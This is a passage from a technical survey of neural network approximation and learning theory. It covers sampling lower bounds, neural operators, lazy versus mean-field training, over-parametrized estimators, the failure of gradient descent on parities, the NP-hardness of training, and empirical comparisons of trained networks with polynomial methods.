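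How high a spike does $U^\alpha$ contain? To avoid $n$ samples, the spike must be about $n^{-1/d}$ wide. If its height is $h$, the zero function already approximates it to within $h$, which is good enough for every $P$ up to $h^{-1/\alpha}$. Larger networks have to reproduce the spike, and so need slopes of about $h\,n^{1/d}$. With weights no larger than 1, a network gets steep slopes by adding up many copies of the same neuron. This can multiply a signal by about $P$ for every two layers of weights, so the steepest possible slope is of order $P^\gamma$ with $\gamma = \lfloor (D+1)/2 \rfloor$. Setting $P = h^{-1/\alpha}$ gives

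$$h\,n^{1/d} \approx h^{-\gamma/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h \approx n^{-\frac1d \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \gamma}}.$$

No method can guarantee an error of smaller order than this height. The sample rate in the uniform norm is therefore at most $\frac1d \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\gamma}$, which stays below $1/d$ however large $\alpha$ is.

Grohs and Voigtlaender also show that this rate is achievable, using the same trade-off as the spacing bound. Sample the target on a regular grid, and return a network with $P$ weights that is as close to the labels as the class allows. The network misses the target by about $P^{-\alpha}$ at the grid points, and slopes of order $P^\gamma$ add up to $P^\gamma n^{-1/d}$ between them. Choosing $P$ to balance the two terms gives exactly the rate above. (The proof shows that such a network exists but offers no practical way to find it.)

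For ten inputs, two hidden layers and $\alpha = 2$, the sample rate is $1/15$, so halving the error takes 41% more weights but 32,768 times as many samples. As $\alpha$ grows, the factor for samples falls towards 1,024 but never below it. Allowing more layers lowers the rate, because deeper networks can make steeper spikes. If the depth is unlimited, no positive sample rate is possible. Letting the magnitude of the weights grow with $P$ also lowers the rate.

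Rates leave out constants, so they can't be used to work out how many samples a particular network needs. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) give explicit numbers in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*. Suppose the target is a ReLU network with 15 inputs and six hidden layers of up to 45 neurons each, and therefore at most 11,116 weights, none larger than 2 in absolute value. By their formula, guaranteeing a uniform error of $1/1024$ for every such target takes at least $10^{160}$ samples.

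This is an extreme case, though. If all the weights are 2 and the biases are zero, the output rises from 0 to about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ across the cube, so an absolute error of $1/1024$ is extraordinarily strict. With smaller weights the number of samples is lower, but it still grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$ as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

### Average error

A narrow spike matters much less in an $L^p$ norm. In the example with a million samples, outputting zero has an $L^2$ error below 0.001, because the spike occupies less than a millionth of the volume. In general, a spike of height $h$ that avoids $n$ samples has an $L^p$ norm of about $h\,n^{-1/p}$, so its volume adds $1/p$ to the exponent. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, use a randomly placed spike to prove that

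$$\text{sample rate in } L^p \;\le\; \frac1p + \frac1d \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \gamma} \;<\; \frac1p + \frac1d.$$

For the $L^2$ norm, the 2021 paper ruled out only rates above $3/2$, while the new bound rules out rates above 0.6 when there are ten inputs.

Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that some method achieves an $L^2$ rate of at least $\alpha/(2\alpha + 2)$, which approaches $1/2$ as $\alpha$ grows and does not depend on the number of inputs. For ten inputs, two hidden layers and $\alpha = 9$, the best possible rate is therefore between 0.45 and 0.59. At a rate of $1/2$, halving the error takes four times as many samples. That is far less than a factor of 1,024, but much more than the 8% increase in weights that halves the error when $\alpha = 9$. Nobody knows whether the upper bound is sharp.

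Spikes also limit how accurately we can estimate the target's average over the cube. Averaging the labels at $n$ random points gives an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, a rate of 1/2. No method has a rate above 2 for this task, or above 1 if the networks that define the class may have unlimited depth.

### Neural operators

A neural operator takes a function as its input, such as the current temperature along a metal rod, and predicts a number or another function, such as the temperature along the rod an hour later. Engineers train these models on solved examples of a differential equation. Each example, or sample, is an input function paired with its correct output, and producing one may require a simulation that takes a lot of computation.

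Deep operator networks, one common design, first reduce the input function to a finite list of numbers and then apply an ordinary network to the list. Grohs and colleagues define a class of target operators by the parametric rate $\alpha$, as before. The list can be of any length, so the class contains versions of the $d$-input problem for every $d$. The bound $1/p + 1/d$ must then hold for every $d$, which leaves

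$$\text{sample rate in } L^p \le \frac1p,$$

however large $\alpha$ is. This assumes that the input functions vary in infinitely many independent directions. The same limit applies to designs that process the input function with integrals, including the widely used Fourier neural operator.

The result is even worse for uniform error. The largest error over a set of input functions is at least as large as any $L^p$ average over that set, so the uniform rate is at most $1/p$ for every $p$, which means it is zero. No method can guarantee that the uniform error falls as fast as $n^{-r}$ for any $r > 0$ when the input functions range over a compact, convex set that no finite-dimensional space contains.

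### Why smooth classes have no such gap

Sobolev classes, which bound a function's derivatives up to some order $s$, also contain spikes. But a spike of width $w$ in such a class can be only about $w^s$ high, as we saw when counting bumps. A spike that avoids $n$ samples is about $n^{-1/d}$ wide, so its height is at most of order $n^{-s/d}$. By a classical theorem, sampling achieves exactly this rate in the uniform norm. It matches the rate $P^{-s/d}$ at which polynomials with $P$ coefficients approximate the class, and smoother targets need fewer samples. (No method can match the faster rate of very deep ReLU networks, $P^{-2s/d}$, with samples.)

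A polynomial in one variable of degree less than $n$ that is zero at $n$ points is zero everywhere, so it cannot spike elsewhere. But a ReLU network with a few dozen weights can be flat outside one small region and rise sharply inside it.

Metric entropy, the number of bits needed to describe any function in a class to within an error of $\varepsilon$, shows the same difference. For a Sobolev class, both the number of bits and the number of samples needed for that error grow like $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$. For $U^\alpha$, the number of bits grows no faster than about $\varepsilon^{-1/\alpha}$, but the number of samples in the uniform norm grows at least like $\varepsilon^{-d}$, so point samples are a very inefficient way to find a short description of the target.

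### How much the worst case tells us

Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that their results disqualify deep learning for problems that demand high uniform accuracy, at least if we know only that networks approximate the target well. This condition matters because the theorems show that every method fails on some target in the class, and the target in the proof is zero except in one tiny cube. Few people modelling the temperature of a metal rod would expect such a function. Berner and colleagues leave open whether such failures are typical.

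They did find a mild version of the problem in 2022 experiments. They gave "teacher" networks random weights, sampled their outputs and trained "student" networks on the samples. In one of the hardest cases, with 100 samples, the student's uniform error was 0.0027, about seven times its $L^2$ error, because the teacher had spikes between the samples. In 2025, Grohs and colleagues hypothesised that limits on sampling may also explain why experiments with neural operators rarely reproduce the theoretical parametric rates.

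Several common restrictions do not remove the gap. Grohs and Voigtlaender report that it remains when large weights are penalised. Li, Grohs and Petersen (*The sampling complexity of learning invertible residual neural networks*, 2024) prove that the number of samples needed for uniform accuracy still grows exponentially with dimension for networks with skip connections whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. The same is true of convolutional versions. Bounding the target's slope isn't enough either, because a spike of width $n^{-1/d}$ can still have a height of order $n^{-1/d}$, so the uniform rate can be no better than $1/d$.

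Changing the kind of data might help more. Samples of the target's derivatives don't help find the spike, because the derivatives are zero wherever the function is flat, but averages over large regions can. If we knew that the target was one of the $4^{10}$ spikes or their negatives, we could take its average over half of the cubes, then over half of those that remain, and so on, and find it with at most 21 averages. Grohs and colleagues expect their bounds to hold for such data in general, but have not proved it. The proofs also rely on ReLU or its square, and as of 2025 no one had proved a gap for smooth activation functions such as GELU.

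### Assumptions that restore better rates

How much we gain from knowing more about the target depends on the norm. The table gives the best possible sample rates, ignoring logarithms.

| What we know about the target | Uniform norm | $L^2$ norm |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to $U^\alpha$ | $\frac{\alpha}{d(\alpha+\gamma)}$ | between $\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+2}$ and $\frac12 + \frac{\alpha}{d(\alpha+\gamma)}$ |
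| Its derivatives up to order $s$ are bounded | $\frac sd$ | $\frac sd$ |
| The Fourier version of its Barron norm is bounded | $\frac1d$ | $\frac12 + \frac1d$ |
| It is Lipschitz and depends on $k$ known inputs | $\frac1k$ | $\frac1k$ |

*$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space* (Voigtlaender, 2022) gives the rates for functions with bounded Barron norm. In the $L^2$ norm, which measures average error, the error falls as fast with the number of samples as with the number of bits used to describe the function (the metric entropy rate), with exponent $1/2 + 1/d$ for both. In the uniform norm, which bounds the error at every input, the exponent is still $1/2 + 1/d$ for bits but only $1/d$ for samples. The constants may also be very large when $d$ is large, so the $L^2$ sampling rate might appear only once the number of samples $n$ is very large.

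To reach the $L^2$ rate, Voigtlaender finds a combination of waves that matches the samples and has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, a technique from compressed sensing. This method is non-linear in the labels. A linear method could not reach the rate, because its output is always a combination of $n$ fixed functions, where $n$ is the number of labels, so Barron's lower bound for fixed basis functions applies. Kernel regression is linear in this sense, as are networks in the lazy training regime if they start from the zero function. With ten inputs, halving the $L^2$ error in these bounds takes about three times as many samples for the non-linear method but 1,024 times as many for a linear one. Barron's procedure, which fits a neural network to random samples, has a guaranteed rate of about $1/4$ for any number of inputs.

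Low-dimensional structure can reduce the number of samples needed even in the uniform norm and even if we don't know exactly what the structure is. Suppose the target has ten inputs and Lipschitz constant 1, but depends on only one input, and we don't know which. For each of the 45 pairs of inputs, divide the square of possible values into 400 cells of side 0.05, which gives 18,000 cells in total. If we draw 4,000 points at random, the expected number of cells without a sample is about 0.8. Since this is less than 1, some set of 4,000 points has a sample in every cell.

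Take any function that fits these samples, has Lipschitz constant 1 and also depends on only one input. It and the target together depend on at most two inputs, so for any $x$ there is a sample that differs from $x$ by at most 0.05 in each of those inputs. The two functions agree at that sample, and each changes by at most 0.05 between there and $x$, so the error is at most 0.1 everywhere. Without the assumption that the functions depend on only one input, the same guarantee takes $5^{10}$ samples, almost ten million.

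The guarantee holds only if the learning method uses the assumption. A fully connected network that fits the 4,000 samples may depend on all ten inputs and have a spike between samples. Berner and colleagues make a similar point about targets that are close to polynomials. We could fit a polynomial first and then build a network that computes it, but this construction would fix most of the weights in advance, which is very different from how people normally train networks.

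## Does gradient descent reach the approximations that exist?

Most of the networks in the earlier sections have weights worked out by hand. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction in which the training loss falls fastest. The loss is generally not convex, as the example $(uv-1)^2$ showed, so gradient descent could stall far from the best weights. Proofs that it does not stall mostly concern very wide networks.

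### When the weights barely move

Let $r_i = f_\theta(x_i) - y_i$ be the error on the $i$-th of $n$ training examples, and let the loss be $\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2$. With very small steps, the weights move with velocity $-\sum_j r_j \nabla f_\theta(x_j)$, where the gradients are with respect to the weights. The errors then change according to

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -K r, \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla f_\theta(x_i) \cdot \nabla f_\theta(x_j).$$

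The matrix $K$ contains the values of the neural tangent kernel on the training inputs. If $K$ stayed constant, the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ would shrink like $e^{-\lambda t}$. The training error would then go to zero if all $n$ eigenvalues were positive. They can all be positive only if the network has at least $n$ weights, because the rank of $K$ cannot exceed the number of weights.

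In general $K$ changes as the weights move, but it changes less in wider networks. To see this, widen the two-weight network $uvx$ to

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m u_r v_r x$$

and train it on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$. Here $K$ is the average of $u_r^2 + v_r^2$, and a short calculation shows that $K^2 - 4f(1)^2/m$ stays constant during training. Suppose that $K = 2$ and $f(1) = 0$ at the start. When the network fits the label, $K$ has risen to $\sqrt{4 + 4/m}$. That is an increase of 41% for $m = 1$ but only 0.5% for $m = 100$, so the error of the wider network shrinks almost exactly like $e^{-2t}$.

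The same thing happens in other networks whose output has a factor $1/\sqrt m$. If each of $m$ neurons moves its weights by about $1/\sqrt m$ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about $m \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt m} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt m} = 1$. For smooth activation functions, the second-order terms add up to only about $m \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt m} \cdot \tfrac1m = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}$. A very wide network therefore stays close to its linear approximation at the initial weights $\theta_0$,

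$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0),$$

which is what makes the training lazy. A proof also needs $K$ to have positive eigenvalues at the start. For this it uses the fact that $K$ is an average over many random neurons, so in a wide network it is close to its expected value.

### What lazy training can approximate

Ji, Telgarsky and Xian (2019), in *Neural tangent kernels, transportation mappings, and universal approximation*, prove that every continuous target has a good approximation this near the starting weights, with error measured as a root-mean-square average. They first write a smoothed version of the target as an infinitely wide network in which each random neuron has moved some distance from its start. Then they sample $m$ of these neurons. As $m$ grows, each neuron contributes a smaller share of the output, and the distance it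 must move shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$.

The drawback is that their width grows roughly like $\delta^{-10d}$ for $d$ inputs, if the target changes by at most $\varepsilon$ over distances up to $\delta$. Almost the same proof gives $\delta^{-2d}$ for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with unrestricted weights. With one input and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the full formulas give about $10^{30}$ and $10^6$ neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Unrestricted networks need far fewer than either number, since the staircase recipe uses ten step neurons for such a target. Because both numbers are upper bounds, they do not prove that keeping the weights near their starting values requires more neurons, and Ji and colleagues left open whether the gap is real.

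Gentile and Welper (2022), in *Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d*, prove a bound for weights that training actually reaches. Their network has one input and computes $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_r \pm\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \theta_r)$. The signs are random and fixed, and gradient descent moves only the bend points $\theta_r$. The loss is the squared error over the whole interval $[-1,1]$, as if there were infinitely many examples. The kernel then has infinitely many eigenvalues, which approach zero. A wave of frequency $\omega$ has the eigenvalue $2/\omega^2$, so the error in a wave ten times as fast shrinks a hundred times as slowly. Gentile and Welper therefore assume that the target has some smoothness $s$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$ (a fractional number of derivatives), which limits how much of the error lies in fast waves. After enough training, the error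 is at most of order

$$m^{-\frac s4 \cdot \frac{1-s}{2-s}}.$$

Joining $m$ evenly spaced points with straight lines achieves an error rate of $m^{-s}$. As $s$ approaches $\tfrac12$, the exponents in the two bounds approach $1/24$ and $1/2$, so halving the error takes about 17 million times as many neurons in the first bound and four times as many points in the second. Part of the gap arises because the signs are fixed, so the network can produce a sharp bend only by stacking many neurons at the same place. The bend points also stay close to their random starting positions, so they cannot gather where the target is most complicated.

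A lazy network's features are fixed before training, so Barron's lower bound for fixed basis functions limits how well the network can approximate targets with many inputs.

### When the neurons move

Dividing the sum of the neurons by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ produces a different limit. Each neuron has so little influence that changing the output by a fixed amount requires the weights to move a distance that does not shrink as $m$ grows. In this mean-field view, we describe a very wide network by the distribution of its neurons' weights, and training changes this distribution.

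The output is linear in the distribution, so the squared loss is convex in the distribution, though not in the weights. In the two-weight example, averaging the solutions $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ gives $(0,0)$, which does not fit the label 1, but a wide network with half its neurons at each solution fits the label because every neuron outputs 1.

Convexity alone does not guarantee success, because gradient descent moves neurons continuously and cannot make them jump. If all the neurons in this example start at $(0,0)$, every gradient is zero and none of them moves. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that training reaches the lowest possible loss if there are infinitely many neurons, the steps are infinitely small, the starting weights cover all directions, and the neurons scale in a regular way with their weights, as ReLU neurons do. The theorem also assumes that the distribution converges to some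 limit, and it gives no bound on the time or the number of neurons needed. Welper notes that later papers give such bounds, but that finding sharp ones for finite networks is still an open problem.

Even an infinitely wide network with zero loss may be a poor guide to a finite one. Suppose the target is $g_1 + g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the outputs of two different neurons, each with mean square 1, and their product averages to zero. Put a fraction $p$ of the neurons at the first and the rest at the second, with output weights $1/p$ and $1/(1-p)$. The network equals the target for every $p$ between 0 and 1. If we now draw only $m$ neurons from this distribution, the expected squared error is

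$$\frac1m\left(\frac1p + \frac{1}{1-p} - 2\right),$$

which is $2/m$ for $p = 0.5$ but $99/m$ for $p = 0.01$. The lopsided network needs about 50 times as many neurons for the same accuracy, and the mean-field loss, which is zero in both cases, gives training no reason to prefer the balanced one.

Welper (2026) proposes using the expected error of the $m$ sampled neurons as the loss. In the example, this loss has a single minimum at $p = 0.5$, where both output weights equal 2. Welper proves that the loss is convex in general, and that at every local minimum the output weight times the size of the neuron's output is the same for all neurons. Networks of $m$ neurons drawn from such a minimum have an expected squared error of at most $2B^2/m$, where $B$ is a version of the target's Barron norm. This achieves Barron's rate without anyone choosing the distribution by hand.

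This theorem describes the minima but does not prove that gradient descent finds them. It also takes the output weights from an exact representation of the target, which we don't have in practice. Welper's computable version averages the best output weights over many random networks of a larger width. This adds error terms that he expects to shrink as that width grows. Minimising the computable version by gradient descent resembles training with dropout.

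The experiments so far are small. Welper trained ReLU networks with 16 to 256 neurons on 100 samples of the function $f(x, y) = x^2$. With dropout, the active neurons contributed about equally, as predicted, and their weights partly lined up with the $x$ direction. But the estimated exponents for how fast the error fell with width ranged from $-0.17$ to $1.91$, and five of the eight were below the predicted $0.5$. Without dropout, the neurons no longer contributed equally, but the overall error was lower and all four exponents were above $1$.

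### A nearly optimal rate from gradient descent

The results so far either assume unlimited data or leave out the error between data points. In *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* Kohler (2025) controls approximation, estimation and optimisation error together, for $n$ noisy examples with bounded inputs. If the target has smoothness $s$, the expected mean squared error is at most of order

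$$n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d} + \epsilon}$$

for any $\epsilon > 0$. Stone proved in 1982 that no method can improve on the exponent $2s/(2s+d)$ for the whole class. The network is heavily over-parameterised, and gradient descent trains all its weights with no penalty term. For ten inputs and $s = 1$, the exponent is $1/6$, so halving the mean squared error takes 64 times as much data.

The estimator is very different from an ordinary network. It sums the outputs of a huge number of small parallel networks with the logistic activation $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The output weights start at zero, and the input weights start at random values in a range that widens with $n$. The step size multiplied by the number of steps is only about $1/(n\log n)$. At the end, the estimator caps its output at a multiple of $\log n$.

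Its size is polynomial in $n$, but the exponent is very large. With one input and $s = 1$, the number of small networks must grow faster than $n^{186}$. Taken literally, that is $10^{372}$ small networks for 100 examples, and the number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of small networks. Kohler and Krzyżak (2025) state in *Statistically guided deep learning* that nobody can compute the estimator in practice.

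The proof needs this size to make it almost certain that a few of the random networks start with inner weights close to those of a good approximation. Gradient descent then only has to give those networks suitable output weights. Training moves the inner weights very little, and Kohler remarks that the rate would be the same if gradient descent adjusted only the output weights, which is a linear problem. Because the movements are small, the network's weights stay bounded. This keeps the network within a set of functions with limited metric entropy, so it does not overfit.

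The method grew out of two earlier papers. Drews and Kohler proved in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate* (2022) that the expected squared error of a similar network goes to zero for every data distribution whose labels have a finite mean square. They called the mechanism "representation guessing", as opposed to representation learning. Their loss included a penalty on large output weights. They dropped this penalty for the case of bounded inputs in *Analysis of the expected L_2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023), and also obtained a rate of about $n^{-1/(1+d)}$, which is nearly optimal only for $s = \tfrac12$.

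Consistency for every distribution is a stronger property than the benign overfitting described in the earlier section. Drews and Kohler cite a 2021 result by Kohler and Krzyżak that an estimator which interpolates its data cannot be consistent for every distribution of the inputs. The consistent networks have more than enough weights to interpolate, so their guarantee depends partly on limits on training.

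Kohler and Krzyżak (2025) try to make the theory usable. Their algorithm chooses the step size and number of steps from the data and keeps the nearly optimal rate. It ran in reasonable time on simulated data with one input. In one of their tests, a network with four layers of 20 neurons and a standard random initialisation returned an almost constant function after training on 100 examples. The fit improved dramatically when the input weights started between $-1{,}000$ and $1{,}000$, the inner weights between $-20$ and $20$, and the output weights at zero. The network could represent a good approximation in both cases, but training reached one only from the second initialisation.

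*Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* by Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) extends the rate to data that are not independent, such as time series whose dependence on the past fades quickly. It also shows that if the inputs lie on a surface of lower dimension $d^*$, the rate depends on $d^*$ rather than $d$.

The question is still open for targets that are compositions of functions with fewer inputs. Suppose a target with ten inputs is composed of functions with two inputs each, all with $s = 1$. Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that suitable networks with the smallest possible training loss then have a mean squared error of about $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes four times as much data, rather than the 64 times needed without this structure. Kohler and colleagues note that nobody knows whether gradient descent achieves this without a network size or a number of steps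 that grows exponentially with $n$. For the simpler case of targets that vary only in a few directions, Welper cites papers, including one by Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi from 2022, in which training moves the inner weights usefully and beats linearised networks.

### Targets that gradient descent cannot find

Gradient descent fails to learn some targets that a small network can compute exactly. The standard example is parity. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, each $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The target $\chi_S(x)$ is the product of the numbers at some subset $S$ of the positions, so it is $-1$ if an odd number of them are $-1$, and $1$ otherwise. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of $d$ neurons can compute any parity by adding up the numbers at the positions in $S$ and applying a zigzag function to the sum. This architecture is therefore near-universal for all $2^d$ parities,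 with error zero.

Gradient descent must discover $S$ from the gradient of the expected loss $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(f_\theta - \chi_S)^2]$, which is

$$\mathbb{E}[f_\theta \nabla f_\theta] - \mathbb{E}[\chi_S \nabla f_\theta].$$

Only the second term depends on $S$. Any two different parities have a product that averages to zero, so they form a set of perpendicular functions of length 1. The squares of a function's components along such a set add up to at most its own squared length. Applying this to each coordinate of $\nabla f_\theta$ gives

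$$\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_S \big|\mathbb{E}[\chi_S \nabla f_\theta]\big|^2 \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\nabla f_\theta|^2}{2^d}.$$

For $d = 60$, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically about $10^{-9}$ of the size of $\nabla f_\theta$. Rounding error in single precision is larger than this, and so is the random error from estimating the gradient with a million examples, which is about one part in a thousand. Gradient descent therefore follows nearly the same path whatever $S$ is, and its final network cannot be close to more than a few of the $2^{60}$ possible targets. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah gave an argument of this kind in 2017.

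More width does not help. Suppose a lazy network starts from the zero function and trains on a million examples of a 60-bit parity until it fits them all. Its output is a combination of a million fixed functions, one for each example. By the same sum-of-squares argument, these functions can capture at most $10^6/2^{60}$, or about $10^{-12}$, of a parity's squared length, averaged over all 60-bit parities. So although the network has zero training error, it does no better on new inputs than outputting zero.

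About 70 noiseless examples almost always determine $S$, so the failure is not due to a lack of data. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and ordinary elimination solves the system. The argument also does not rule out every gradient method. If we know that $S$ has three positions out of 30, there are only 4,060 candidates, and the informative part of the gradient is typically about $1/64$ of the total, which a modest number of examples can reveal. In 2020 Abbe and Sandon designed networks on which stochastic gradient descent, using one example at a time, can carry out any efficient learning algorithm, including elimination. Their architecture and starting weights are very artificial, but the result shows that the failure depends on how the gradients are computed and where training starts.

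Telgarsky's sawtooths, which deep networks compute so cheaply, cause similar trouble. Let the target be $g_{20}$, which has $2^{19}$ teeth on $[0,1]$. For any function $\varphi$ whose rises and falls add up to $V$, integration by parts gives

$$\Big|\int_0^1 \big(g_{20}(x) - \tfrac12\big)\,\varphi(x)\,dx\Big| \le 2^{-23}\,V.$$

If $\varphi$ is one coordinate of $\nabla f_\theta$ and does not oscillate a great deal, the gradient for the target $g_{20}$ differs from the gradient for the constant $\tfrac12$ by only about one part in ten million. Training then moves the network towards the constant, which has a mean squared error of $1/12$, even if the architecture has the 20 layers needed to compute $g_{20}$ exactly. The gradient becomes informative only once the network already oscillates about as fast as the target.

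Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved a general version in 2021. Gradient descent can learn a function with a deep network only if a shallow network can approximate that function at least slightly better than a trivial guess. This rules out learning the most extreme examples of functions that need depth, but not all of them. Safran and Lee proved in 2022 that gradient descent can train a network with two hidden layers to learn the indicator function of a ball, for some input distributions on which a network with one hidden layer of reasonable size cannot approximate it accurately.

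### NP-hardness

Other results apply to every possible training algorithm, but only in the worst case. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold neurons and a threshold output can classify a given set of examples correctly. So no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every data set unless P = NP. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that this worst-case result does not imply that the training problems that arise in practice are hard.

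Over-parameterisation removes this obstacle to fitting the data, because the hardness comes from requiring a small network. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) proves that training two ReLU neurons is NP-hard, but gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for networks with as many neurons as data points. This case is easy because, with one neuron per data point, one can fit arbitrary labels by solving the triangular system.

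The difficulty of training also depends on the number of inputs. The 2018 paper shows that training two ReLUs takes only polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed. In *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, Froese and Hertrich (2023) prove that training a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even with two inputs, when the number of neurons can grow with the data. They also prove that training just four ReLUs to fit the data exactly is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs $d$. Under the standard assumption FPT ≠ W[1], this rules out any algorithm whose running time is some function of $d$ times a fixed power of the number of examples.

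More precise lower bounds on training time relied on an assumption that has since been refuted. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier concluded in 2022 that known brute-force methods, whose running time is a power of $n$ that grows with $d$, were essentially the best possible. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT with $N$ variables takes at least $2^{cN}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this hypothesis in October 2026 by solving 3-SAT in $2^{O(N \log\log N/\sqrt{\log N})}$ steps.

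The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results still hold because they do not depend on that hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues also show that many of the lost bounds hold with a slightly smaller exponent under an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. In *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, Molter (2026) recovers others assuming only FPT ≠ W[1]. Neither paper deals with neural networks, so someone would have to check the bounds on training time proof by proof. If a proof starts from the problem of finding $k$ mutually connected points in a graph of $n$ points, a new, unproved hypothesis by Szeider, which Molter describes, might restore the original bound. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves that problem in time $F(k)\,n^{o(k)}$ for any computable function $F$.

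## How accurately do trained networks reproduce known functions?

Most guarantees for gradient descent apply to networks that are not used in practice. For ordinary networks, we can measure how closely training approximates a function by choosing the function ourselves, training a network on samples of it, and comparing the network's output with the function at many new points.

### Networks against polynomials

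Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, ran this test on ReLU networks with up to 20 hidden layers. They drew up to about 1,000 noiseless samples at random from the cube $(-1,1)^d$, trained the networks with Adam, and repeated each experiment with 20 sets of samples. They measured the relative $L^2$ error, which is the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square size of the target. For functions of eight inputs, they computed it from 1.9 million test points.

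They compared the networks with a polynomial method that applies compressed sensing (described earlier for waves) to a fixed list of about 3,000 polynomials.

| Target | Polynomials | Best networks |
|---|---|---|
| Very smooth, 8 inputs | nearly 8 correct digits | at most 3 digits |
| Less smooth, 8 inputs | error of about 0.02 | error of about 0.004 |
| Jump from 0 to 1 across a plane, 2 or 4 inputs | no convergence | at most 2 digits |

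The very smooth target is $\exp\big(-(\cos x_1 + \dots + \cos x_8)/64\big)$. It varies so little that the best constant approximation already has a relative error of about 0.006, so three correct digits is a modest result. The stopping rule partly explains the low accuracy, because most runs used single precision and stopped when the mean squared training error reached $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a typical error of 0.0007. But Adcock and Dexter also trained some networks in double precision with a tolerance of $5 \times 10^{-16}$, a typical error of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, and these still rarely approximated smooth targets to more than four digits. Some of the deepest networks met the single-precision tolerance but had spikes between the samples.

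The sampling limits of Grohs and Voigtlaender can't explain the failure on the smooth target, because the polynomials recovered it from the same kind of samples. (The polynomial method did get some help. Adcock and Dexter set its error tolerance using the target's exact coefficients, which one would not know in practice.)

The architecture doesn't explain the errors either, because Adcock and Dexter prove that some network and training procedure match the guarantee for compressed sensing. For a suitable class of analytic functions, the uniform error falls like $e^{-\gamma s^{1/d}}$ for some $\gamma > 0$, where $s$ is roughly the square root of the number of samples. The network's hidden layers have fixed weights that compute polynomials, and training adjusts only the output weights, one per polynomial. This method is compressed sensing written as a network, so it would do as badly as compressed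 sensing on functions with jumps.

A steep ReLU ramp with a few weights can approximate the jump to any $L^2$ accuracy, but Adcock and Dexter note that the trained weights never grew large enough for this. The data would have limited the accuracy anyway. With 1,000 random samples of one input, the nearest samples on either side of the jump are typically about 0.002 from it. Placing the jump midway between them gives a typical relative error of about 0.03, so one could expect about two digits of accuracy at best.

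### How many straight pieces training uses

The theorems about the benefits of depth rely on ReLU networks with on the order of $N^K$ straight pieces, for one input and $K$ layers of $N$ neurons. Chen, Gamst and Walker (2016), in *The Empirical Size of Trained Neural Networks*, report that after standard initialisation and a few training steps, networks have only about $NK$ pieces, or roughly one per neuron. In a companion paper, *Knots in random neural networks* (2018), they counted the bends in untrained networks of 35 different sizes. The count differed from the number of neurons by less than 0.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 9%. A network with five layers of 200 neurons therefore starts with about 1,000 bends, although the maximum is around $3 \times 10^{11}$.

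A neuron adds a bend wherever its weighted sum crosses zero, and in a random network this happens about once per neuron. To produce a sawtooth, a neuron in a late layer must cross zero thousands of times. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that this requires either very steep slopes or weights so well coordinated that every rise and fall passes through the same level. They prove that with $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, where $n \ge d$, the average number of linear regions per unit volume is at most

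$$\frac{(Tn)^d}{d!},$$

where $T$ depends on the typical slopes and on how the biases are spread, but not directly on depth. The bound could loosen during training if the slopes grew. In their experiments on handwritten digits, though, the number of regions in a two-dimensional slice of the input space started near $n^2/2$ and changed little over 20 epochs.

Having few pieces limits a network's accuracy only if the target function requires more. In 2016 Chen and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 500 neurons, and about 750,000 weights, on 1,000 samples of a rapid sawtooth. After 20,000 epochs the network had stopped changing and fitted only part of the wave. It might have done better with a different initialisation, because its biases started at zero, which made it learn from the centre outwards.

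Qi, Wei and colleagues (*Expressivity Saturation*, 2026) trained networks on target functions with a known number of straight pieces. The networks had three equal hidden layers and up to 192 neurons in total, and a run counted as successful if the error stayed below 0.02 everywhere. The smallest networks that succeeded had 108 neurons for 4 pieces and between 138 and 150 for 8 to 16 pieces. No network succeeded on targets with 24 or 32 pieces.

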